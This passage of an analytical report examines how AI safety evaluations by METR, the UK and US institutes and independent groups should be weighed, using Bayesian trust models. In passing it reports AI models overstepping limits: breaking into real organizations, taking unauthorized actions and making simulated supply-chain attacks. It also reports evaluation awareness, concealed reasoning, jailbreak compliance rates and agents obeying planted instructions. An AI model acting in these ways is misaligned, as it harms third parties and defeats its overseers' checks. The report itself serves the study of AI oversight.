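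In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). It received five unpublished passages of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment, which it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness, and reasoning that conceals a model's aims, more thoroughly. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed both versions but advised readers to start with its review of the original.

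METR's May 2026 review covered a section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. Anthropic shared more non-public material for this review, and METR also used some from the earlier one. METR found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed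 with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed anyway because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field.

Anthropic also prepared a revised version of the "Risks from automated R&D" section. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

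Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that part of the report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its comments led METR to make minor changes but not to change any conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the outcome as METR questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

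In all three reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but found fault with the argument, so optimists can quote the conclusion and pessimists the criticism. METR's reasons for agreeing in March and May strengthen the pessimists' case. In March it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and in May it relied partly on the lack of public reports. This is reasonable evidence that the model was not very dangerous, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it comes too late for anyone who thinks the danger begins with use inside the company.

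### Whether a clean result can count

When a test would probably have found a dangerous ability, finding nothing is evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has such an ability. If the testers would find it nine times out of ten when it exists, and never report it when it doesn't, a clean result should lower the estimate to about 2%. If they would find it only three times out of ten, the estimate should fall to about 15%. A pessimist can justify ignoring a clean result entirely only by claiming that the testers would never have found the ability. That claim is plausible if a capable model is hiding its abilities, but not if a model simply fails to write a working exploit.

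Much of the disagreement is about how often the tests would catch a problem, and developers seldom publish that figure. Anthropic learned by accident that one of its own searches had missed a case. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during hacking tests. It had found the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

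Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This is much better evidence than the July search, and finding the four known cases again was a small check that the search worked. A stronger check would have used cases unknown to the people who designed it. A pessimist may also object to using Claude to judge Claude.

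A developer can be mistaken about its safeguards as well as its models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months, so anyone who had been reassured by the filters was wrong about those chats. Better testing of the models would not have revealed this.

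Developers also answer the charge that they find whatever suits them. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, Dario Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. One was to keep biological filters that block so many harmless requests that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had a substantial cost. They are fair evidence that Anthropic sometimes acts on inconvenient results, but they do not show that its tests would detect the next problem.

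In November, Anthropic also conceded that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company recommended that developers publish their statistical uncertainty and document their tests well enough for others to repeat them.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. Pessimists welcomed his account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson is a useful witness because he is not especially worried about human extinction. But his complaint was about the companies' culture, and it does not show that the scores they report are wrong.

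Mowshowitz's reactions show that a pessimist can accept reassuring results. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called the August Risk Report "a moderately positive update overall", assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Its admissions of mistakes contributed to this view, because he had expected mistakes of that size but had not expected the company to admit them all. He accepted Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2's biological weapons risk and tentatively accepted that its misalignment risk was low, but rejected the judgment on automated research, where the estimate was close to the threshold.

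He accepted the biological result mostly because the model was only a modest improvement on one that had caused no catastrophe. He was not convinced that Anthropic's method would give warning before a model that could cause one appeared.

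## How far a tester's interests should weaken a result

Skeptics and pessimists agree that a developer's interests are a reason to give its reports less weight, but they rarely say how much less. A reader who discounts a report heavily, instead of dismissing it, still has to change their mind a little.

The usual measure of a report's weight is the **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more probable the report is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so a report with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. If a skeptic sees a 5% chance of danger, or odds of 1 to 19, a report with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 19, or about 21%.

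### A simple model of trust

Suppose a tester announces whether an AI system is dangerous. The tester is honest with probability *t*, and an honest tester gets the answer right 90% of the time. Otherwise the tester is self-interested and gives the answer that suits it 90% of the time, whatever the truth. Readers estimate *t* themselves, and can reach different values for the same tester.

Suppose a tester gains from alarm and a reader puts *t*, the probability that the tester is honest, at 0.2. If the system is dangerous, honest and self-interested testers both report danger 90% of the time. If it is harmless, an honest tester mistakenly reports danger 10% of the time, and a self-interested one still reports it 90% of the time. The chance of an alarming report about a harmless system is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. An alarming report is therefore 0.9/0.74, or about 1.2, times as likely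 if the system is dangerous as if it is harmless.

If the same tester calls the system harmless, against its own interest, the ratio is 0.26/0.1, or 2.6. In general, the ratio is 0.9/(0.9 − 0.8*t*) for a report that suits the tester and 1 + 8*t* for one that doesn't.

The table compares a reader who trusts the tester little with one who trusts it a lot. The skeptic initially puts the chance of danger at 5% and reads an alarming report, while the pessimist initially puts it at 60% and reads a reassuring one.

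| Trust in the tester (*t*) | Does the report suit the tester? | Likelihood ratio | Skeptic ends at | Pessimist ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 1.2 | 6% | 55% |
| 0.2 | No | 2.6 | 12% | 37% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 5 | 21% | 23% |
| 0.9 | No | 8.2 | 30% | 15% |

A finding against the tester's interest counts for more than one that favors it, unless the reader trusts the tester completely. In that case both findings have a likelihood ratio of 9, which is the maximum because an honest tester still errs one time in ten. A skeptic who starts at 5% therefore can't get past about 32% on one report, however much they trust the tester. To go further, they need a better test or more testers.

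### Disagreement about which way the interest points

Skeptics think a developer gains from alarm, and pessimists think it gains from reassurance. Suppose both set *t* at 0.2 and read the same alarming report. The skeptic thinks the report suits the developer, applies a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and moves from 5% to 6%. The pessimist thinks it goes against the developer's interest, applies 2.6 and moves from 60% to 80%. If the report is reassuring instead, the ratios swap, so the skeptic falls from 5% to 2% and the pessimist only from 60% to 55%.

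Each camp thus gives about twice as much weight to reports it agrees with as to reports it disagrees with, though neither is reasoning badly. Mixed evidence can even move the camps further apart. If one developer published an alarming report and another published a reassuring one on the same question, the skeptic would end at about 2.4% and the pessimist at about 76%.

Readers who admitted that they did not know which result the tester's interest favored, and gave each direction even odds, would apply a ratio of about 1.4 to either kind of report. That ratio would shift their views only slightly, but both camps would move in the same direction. They could also judge the direction of the interest separately for each finding, since some warnings help sales and others hurt them.

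### What a surprising report costs the tester

So far the reader's trust in the tester has stayed fixed, but a report is also evidence about the tester. Suppose a skeptic thinks a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that the tester gains from alarm but has a 50% chance of being honest. The skeptic expects an honest tester to report danger only 14% of the time, because most systems are probably harmless, and a self-interested one to do so 90% of the time. After an alarming report, the skeptic's trust should fall from 50% to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.9), or about 13%.

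The same report raises the skeptic's estimate of danger from 5% to about 9%. If the tester then warns about a different system, which the skeptic also thought 5% likely to be dangerous, the estimate for that system rises only to 5.6%, because the tester lost most of its credibility with the first warning.

Trust falls this far because the report both surprises the skeptic and serves the tester's interests. If the skeptic thought the tester gained from reassuring results, the same alarming report would raise their trust slightly, to 58%.

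A tester can also earn trust in advance. If it had already called another system harmless, against its supposed interest, the skeptic's trust would have risen to about 90%, and the later alarm would raise their estimate of danger to about 20%. The result should be the same if the reassuring report comes second, because it should make the skeptic take the earlier alarm more seriously, but a skeptic who has stopped reading the tester's reports won't do this.

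Experiments suggest that people do revise their trust in this way, though not always. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, had 131 people rate the reliability of imaginary sources from 0 to 10, then rate them again after reading a claim from each, such as a recommendation of valium for a severe cough. Ratings fell by about 1.1 points after unexpected claims and rose by about 0.5 after expected ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people, the rise after expected claims was similar, but the fall after unexpected ones was only 0.2 points and could have been zero.

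Lost trust in a source can return when other sources agree with it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people about the chance of a British stock market crash within six months, then showed them three economists who each predicted one. Trust in the first economist fell after the first prediction and had almost recovered by the third. Those economists had no stated interest in a crash. A skeptic who suspects every tester of gaining from alarm should regain trust much more slowly. In the example above, a second alarm from a separate tester raises trust in the first only from 13% to about 16%.

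### The temptation to agree with the audience

A tester that expects to lose trust over surprising results has a reason to avoid publishing them. *Media Bias and Reputation*, by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), models this problem for news outlets. Some outlets always know the truth, and others receive information that is only usually right. Readers can't tell which kind they are reading, but they know that poorly informed outlets are wrong more often. When an outlet reports something they think very unlikely, such as successful cold fusion, they conclude that it is probably poorly informed. The weaker outlets therefore slant their reports toward what readers already believe, even though readers want only the truth and the outlets have no political aims.

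Their formula gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose an evaluator is right 90% of the time, and its audience is 80% sure an AI system is harmless and never learns the truth. A perfect evaluator would call such systems harmless 80% of the time, but this one, reporting candidly, would do so only 74% of the time and would look less accurate as a result. To match the perfect evaluator's rate, it would have to report about 23% of its alarming results as harmless, and it has a reason to do so even if nobody pays it.

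The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth afterwards, and disappears once that is likely enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that when weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time, and that New York Times sports editors' football picks from 1994 to 2000 showed no overall favoritism toward New York teams. These examples are only suggestive, since weather and football differ from politics in other ways.

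Quick feedback also makes a distrusted tester's reports more informative. If fear of exposure cut a self-interested tester's false alarms from 90% to 50%, the ratio for its alarming reports at *t* = 0.2 would rise from 1.2 to 2.1. Claims about software flaws can get such feedback within months, but a claim that a future system would escape human control may get none until it is too late to matter.

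Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider two groups of readers with opposite beliefs. In one possible outcome, each group reads its own outlet, which slants toward that group's beliefs. But an outlet with equal numbers of readers from both groups gains nothing by slanting, because whatever raises its reputation with one group lowers it with the other. An evaluator that both camps read would have a similar reason to be candid. However, this result assumes groups of equal size whose beliefs exactly mirror each other, unlike those of a skeptic at 5% and a pessimist at 60%.

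### Two testers with one funder

More testers help much only if their errors are independent. Suppose the skeptic again starts at 5%, each tester has an even chance of being honest, and two testers both report danger. If the testers are independent, their ratios multiply (1.8 × 1.8) and the skeptic moves to about 15%. If they share a funder who biases either both of them or neither, the combined ratio is only about 2.0 and the skeptic moves to 9.4%. One report alone would have moved the skeptic to 8.7%, so the second adds only 0.7 percentage points.

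Adding more testers with the same funder doesn't solve this. Their combined ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 here. Even a hundred agreeing reports would leave the skeptic below 10%, because the funder could have produced all of them.

The model of news outlets has a similar result. When outlets have separate, competing owners, slant falls as their number grows, because each risks exposure by the others. If one owner holds them all, they confirm one another's stories, and slant stays the same however many there are. The single-owner result assumes that the outlets are all equally good, but adding evaluators may likewise fail to reduce bias if their reputations rise and fall together.

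Madsen and colleagues tested whether people make this kind of adjustment. After three economists had predicted a crash, participants put its probability at 0.65 on average, up from 0.29 at the start. The researchers then told them that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same economic models. The average estimate fell to 0.55 when the school had an excellent reputation and to 0.32 when it had a poor one. Agreement among evaluators who share a method therefore counts for somewhat less, even when the method is good, because a mistake in it would mislead all of them. Each participant saw both versions of the school, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two estimates.

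### Where the model breaks down

A tester's interests are only one reason to doubt its results. Collins and colleagues describe a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which an unreliable source answers as if by tossing a coin. If a skeptic worries that a tester may be careless in this way, an alarming report lowers the skeptic's trust in the tester from 50% to 22%, even when the tester has nothing to gain. To avoid this loss of trust, the tester would have to show that its methods were sound, because removing every conflict of interest would not prevent it.

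In the model, an honest tester's mistakes are also equally likely in both directions, although an AI system's failure on a test is weaker evidence than its success. Suppose an honest tester catches 60% of dangerous systems and raises a false alarm about 5% of harmless ones. An alarming report then has a likelihood ratio of 12, while a reassuring one has a ratio of only 2.4. A pessimist who thought a system 60% likely to be dangerous, and who trusted this tester completely, would still think it 39% likely after a clean result, so their remaining doubt would not be an accusation of dishonesty.

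People sometimes believe a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source. When Collins and colleagues attributed claims to unreliable sources, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, belief in the claims fell by 0.7 points out of 10 in one experiment and by 1.7 in another. In the source-trust model, the ratio never drops below 1, so a worthless source should leave belief unchanged.

A developer's warning is evidence that its system is safe only if the developer is more likely to warn about a harmless system than a dangerous one. That is possible, since a company with a weak product might need the publicity and a company with a dangerous one might fear regulators. But a skeptic who believes this must also accept that a developer's silence is evidence of danger, and few skeptics argue that.

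The hardest problem is that people may not estimate trust and danger the way the model assumes. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, asked why members of the public disagree so persistently about facts on which most expert scientists agree. They proposed that people tend to form views of risk that suit their values, and their correlational and experimental evidence supported this. It also showed that values shape whether people think the experts agree. On this account, a skeptic and a pessimist could look at the same evaluators and come away with different ideas of what the experts think.

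Bias toward results people already agree with is hard to distinguish from ordinary updating. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite an experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results matched their own views. They also cite a survey in which nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. Psychologists often take the death penalty experiment as a sign that people want their beliefs confirmed, but Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that it is equally consistent with careful reasoning from different starting points.

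The two explanations predict different losses of trust. A skeptic who puts the chance of danger at 5% and the chance that a tester is honest at 50% has grounds to lower the second figure to 13% after one alarming report, but not to zero. They should also raise their estimate of danger. The tester's interests can't justify a collapse in trust with no change at all in that estimate.

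## Choosing a tester: government institutes

Both camps discount a developer's results partly because the developer has a model to sell. Government institutes don't, but those in Britain and the United States can test a company's unreleased models only with its consent, and they answer to politicians who have their own hopes for the industry. For cars, American federal officials run crash tests with dummies, publish the results and set safety standards. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* uses this comparison to show how little of the same exists for AI.

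### The case for a state tester and the case against

Taxpayers fund a government institute, so it doesn't lose a customer when it publishes an unwelcome result. Its staff can also hold security clearances, which let them use classified knowledge of threats when they test for hacking and biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar argument in 2024, adding that independent testers have legitimacy because they are free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for.

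Governments do have interests in the results, though. Ministers may want AI companies to invest in their country, or want their own country's companies to beat a rival country's. They can also replace an institute's director or change its remit. And an institute that can test unreleased models only with the developers' consent has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if they don't pay its staff.

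An institute with no duty to publish can also mislead people by staying silent. Suppose it judges models correctly 90% of the time, publishes every reassuring result and holds back half of the alarming ones. It would publish nothing about 45% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Silence would be nine times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, which makes it as strong a warning as a published alarming result. But readers can infer this only if they know the institute tested the model, and often they don't.

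### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, the month Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it sits under a minister. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with drawing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with its American counterpart.

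On February 14, 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change was narrower in practice than the new name suggests, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 still covered political persuasion and people's use of chatbots for emotional support.

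AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and it would need legislation to get that power. This became a practical problem in September 2026. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

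Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model beyond that one. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on October 12 that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

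Narayan also promised to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* in ITPro.

AISI also has wide discretion over what it publishes. Its Trends Report pooled two years of results from more than 30 systems, but it did not compare named models or developers, and it left out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Withholding those details makes sense for biological weapons. Together, though, these omissions mean that nobody could use the report to check a particular company's claim. AISI does name models in separate posts about individual tests.

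A clean result from AISI may also rest on less work than an alarming one. Under the plan it described in 2024, AISI gives every model quick automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the write-up. It does more intensive work, such as weeks of probing by experts, only if the results are concerning or surprising. AISI acknowledged that the quick tests are not very accurate and give little confidence that they have found a model's full ability. The plan is a sensible use of limited staff, but a pessimist has reason to ask how intensively AISI tested a model that got a clean result.

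### The simulated network attacks of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and claimed a leap in its hacking ability. This gave AISI a chance to test an alarming claim while people were still arguing about it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's hardest capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

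These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the kind of system that runs industrial equipment.

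In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Average steps out of 32 | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | 0 of 10 |
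| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. The jump from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no other model had finished, is better evidence that it had improved.

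AISI acknowledged that its test networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The testers also told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had got it inside, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so that test did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment.

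The tests may also have understated the models' abilities. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected better results with a higher one.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, but AISI declined to call this a new trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, it had few timings of humans doing those six, and both models solved nearly all of them.

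### How people used the results

Skeptics found support in AISI's findings. Tom Quinn, writing for the trade publication Digit, wrote that the jury was "still out" on whether Mythos posed the threat that Anthropic described, because AISI couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Quinn represented that conclusion fairly, but AISI had also called Mythos a step up from earlier models, in a field that was already improving quickly.

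Others took the tests as confirmation. Airbus Protect (2026), a consultancy, described Mythos's abilities as "claimed" and turned to AISI for evidence. It then called AISI's evaluation the first rigorous test of the model against "real-world cyber capabilities". AISI had claimed much less for its test, which was a simulation with no defenders.

GPT-5.5 gave skeptics a second argument. If it matched Mythos and its launch caused no catastrophe, Anthropic's warning looked exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, examined this argument in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's. It found that some of the confusion arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partner companies in April was much stronger,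 about seven months ahead of the existing trend, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

A state tester can test only the version it receives, so AISI's first published result came from a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were already using. AISI corrected the result a month later, but by then people had formed opinions from the first figure.

Epoch concluded that the hacking abilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'", though it agreed with part of the skeptics' case. It found a large improvement in turning known flaws into attacks, but couldn't tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. AISI's network test didn't show this either, and it didn't measure the false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie had asked for. The test confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack, but left Anthropic's claim about thousands of serious flaws largely unchecked.

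Pessimists have reason to treat AISI's numbers as a lower bound, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend for any test of ability. The May results support this, since the figure for finishing the attack doubled within weeks. But most pessimists already believed Anthropic's warning, so their agreement shows little about how much they trust AISI.

### The American center

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. It and the British institute then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December.

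In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing "safety" from the title. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The center has very little money, and it has brought in a company to help with its tests. In February 2025 Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, announced that it had become an evaluator for the institute. The partnership's first benchmark appeared about 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The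 models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. That makes the scores more meaningful, but outsiders can't check the questions. Both skeptics and pessimists could also object that a company whose customers include developers helped write the government's test.

The center had more serious troubles in 2026. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the center as acting director. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.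 That counts against the view that developers want weak testers, although a developer might also prefer a friendly federal tester to fifty state regulators.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, and even a well-funded center would not reassure many pessimists if the White House reviewed its reports.

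In August, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It still had not released the document in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which tests a company had agreed to or what result would count as a failure.

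### The DeepSeek evaluation and trade policy

CAISI's best-known publication concerned a foreign rival. On September 30, 2025, it compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the main findings:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
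- When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

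Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI".

The objection is that the evaluation served trade policy. Lutnick's department promotes American exports and restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so he had a commercial message to deliver. The choice of subject was also political, since Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models and publish the results, and CAISI's mandate includes advancing American leadership in AI.

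This is a good reason to distrust the framing, but a weaker one to distrust the numbers. NIST seems to have overstated one headline finding, that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. The security results are harder to dismiss because the gap between 94% and 8% is so large. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's models, so a doubter could rerun the public benchmarks without permission from either government, though not the private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

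The private tests matter because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or not. NIST later evaluated DeepSeek V4 on both kinds of test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The wider gap may be the more accurate one, but a reader who suspects CAISI of favoring American companies has to take the PortBench scores on trust. In the same evaluation, V4 did beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems, 97% to 92%.

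British results offer some support for the American ones. In 2026 AISI found that V4 and another open model were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July the two institutes published a joint assessment that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking. So Chinese models probably do lag. But AISI also found that the gap had narrowed, since it had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, and this is hard to reconcile with claims of American dominance.

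### The European Commission

The European Union is the exception to voluntary access. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission may do so to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, or when a company has not supplied enough information to judge whether it is obeying the law. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

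In principle, this power would have solved AISI's problem in September. But the law applies to models placed on the European market, so it may not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it, which is where many pessimists think the danger begins. The Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation under this power so far. Fines also can't make a developer give testers the help they need to run a difficult test well, such as advice on how to get the best out of its model.

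### Whether either camp treats these bodies as neutral

AISI could persuade both sides because it has published results that support each. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported no evidence, as of late 2025, that models were trying to copy themselves or deliberately fail tests without being told to.

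AISI has also published unflattering results when its access to models was in doubt. On September 28, 2026, four days after the report that the White House wanted models kept from British testers, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made more unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target depends on. The timing suggests that AISI does not care only about keeping its access.

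AISI's own testing has gone wrong as well. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In October it published an account of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during that incident. A tester needs both honesty and competence, and disclosing the mistake should make readers trust AISI's honesty more and its competence less.

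Still, people on each side mostly cite the government institutes' results that help their case. David Sacks welcomed the British researchers' criticism of tests for scheming, and Quinn emphasized what AISI could not establish about Mythos. No prominent skeptic is known to have dropped an argument because of AISI's alarming results. Epoch came closest to treating those results as the findings of a neutral referee, but it was assessing the dispute as an outsider.

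The American center would have more trouble persuading both sides. Its best-known finding suited the government that ordered it, it has stopped publishing, and its staff may now answer to the White House. A skeptic could accept its results on Chinese models, and a pessimist could accept an alarming result on an American model, since such a result would go against the administration's hands-off policy. Neither would have much reason to believe a reassuring report on an American model.

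The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". It is reasonable to hold the institutes to the same standard. Joint testing would help, because two governments are less likely to both have a motive to distort the results in the same way. Schneier on Security called for international coordination for similar reasons. But Britain and the United States are allies, and agreeing about a Chinese model does little to test their independence. The most recent joint tests of American models on AISI's list of publications are from late 2024, before either institute changed its name.

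## Choosing a tester: independent organizations, their funders and their ties

An independent evaluator does not answer to a government minister, but it needs funding and access to developers' systems. METR, the most prominent of these organizations, has critics on both sides. David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Some pessimists share METR's worries about AI but think evaluators depend too heavily on developers' goodwill.

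Anyone who wants a different tester has few to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI companies, told NPR that there are a few dozen organizations in the field worldwide. The table compares seven of them. A dash means that this report makes no claim either way.

| Organization | Legal form | Who pays | Model access from developers | Known ties to developers | Conflict policy |
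|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Free tokens and unreleased models | Office shared with developers' staff, personal relationships | Published |
| Apollo Research | — | Its clients, at market rates | Agreement with OpenAI | Former staff at OpenAI | Published in part |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | — | Agreement with OpenAI | — | — |
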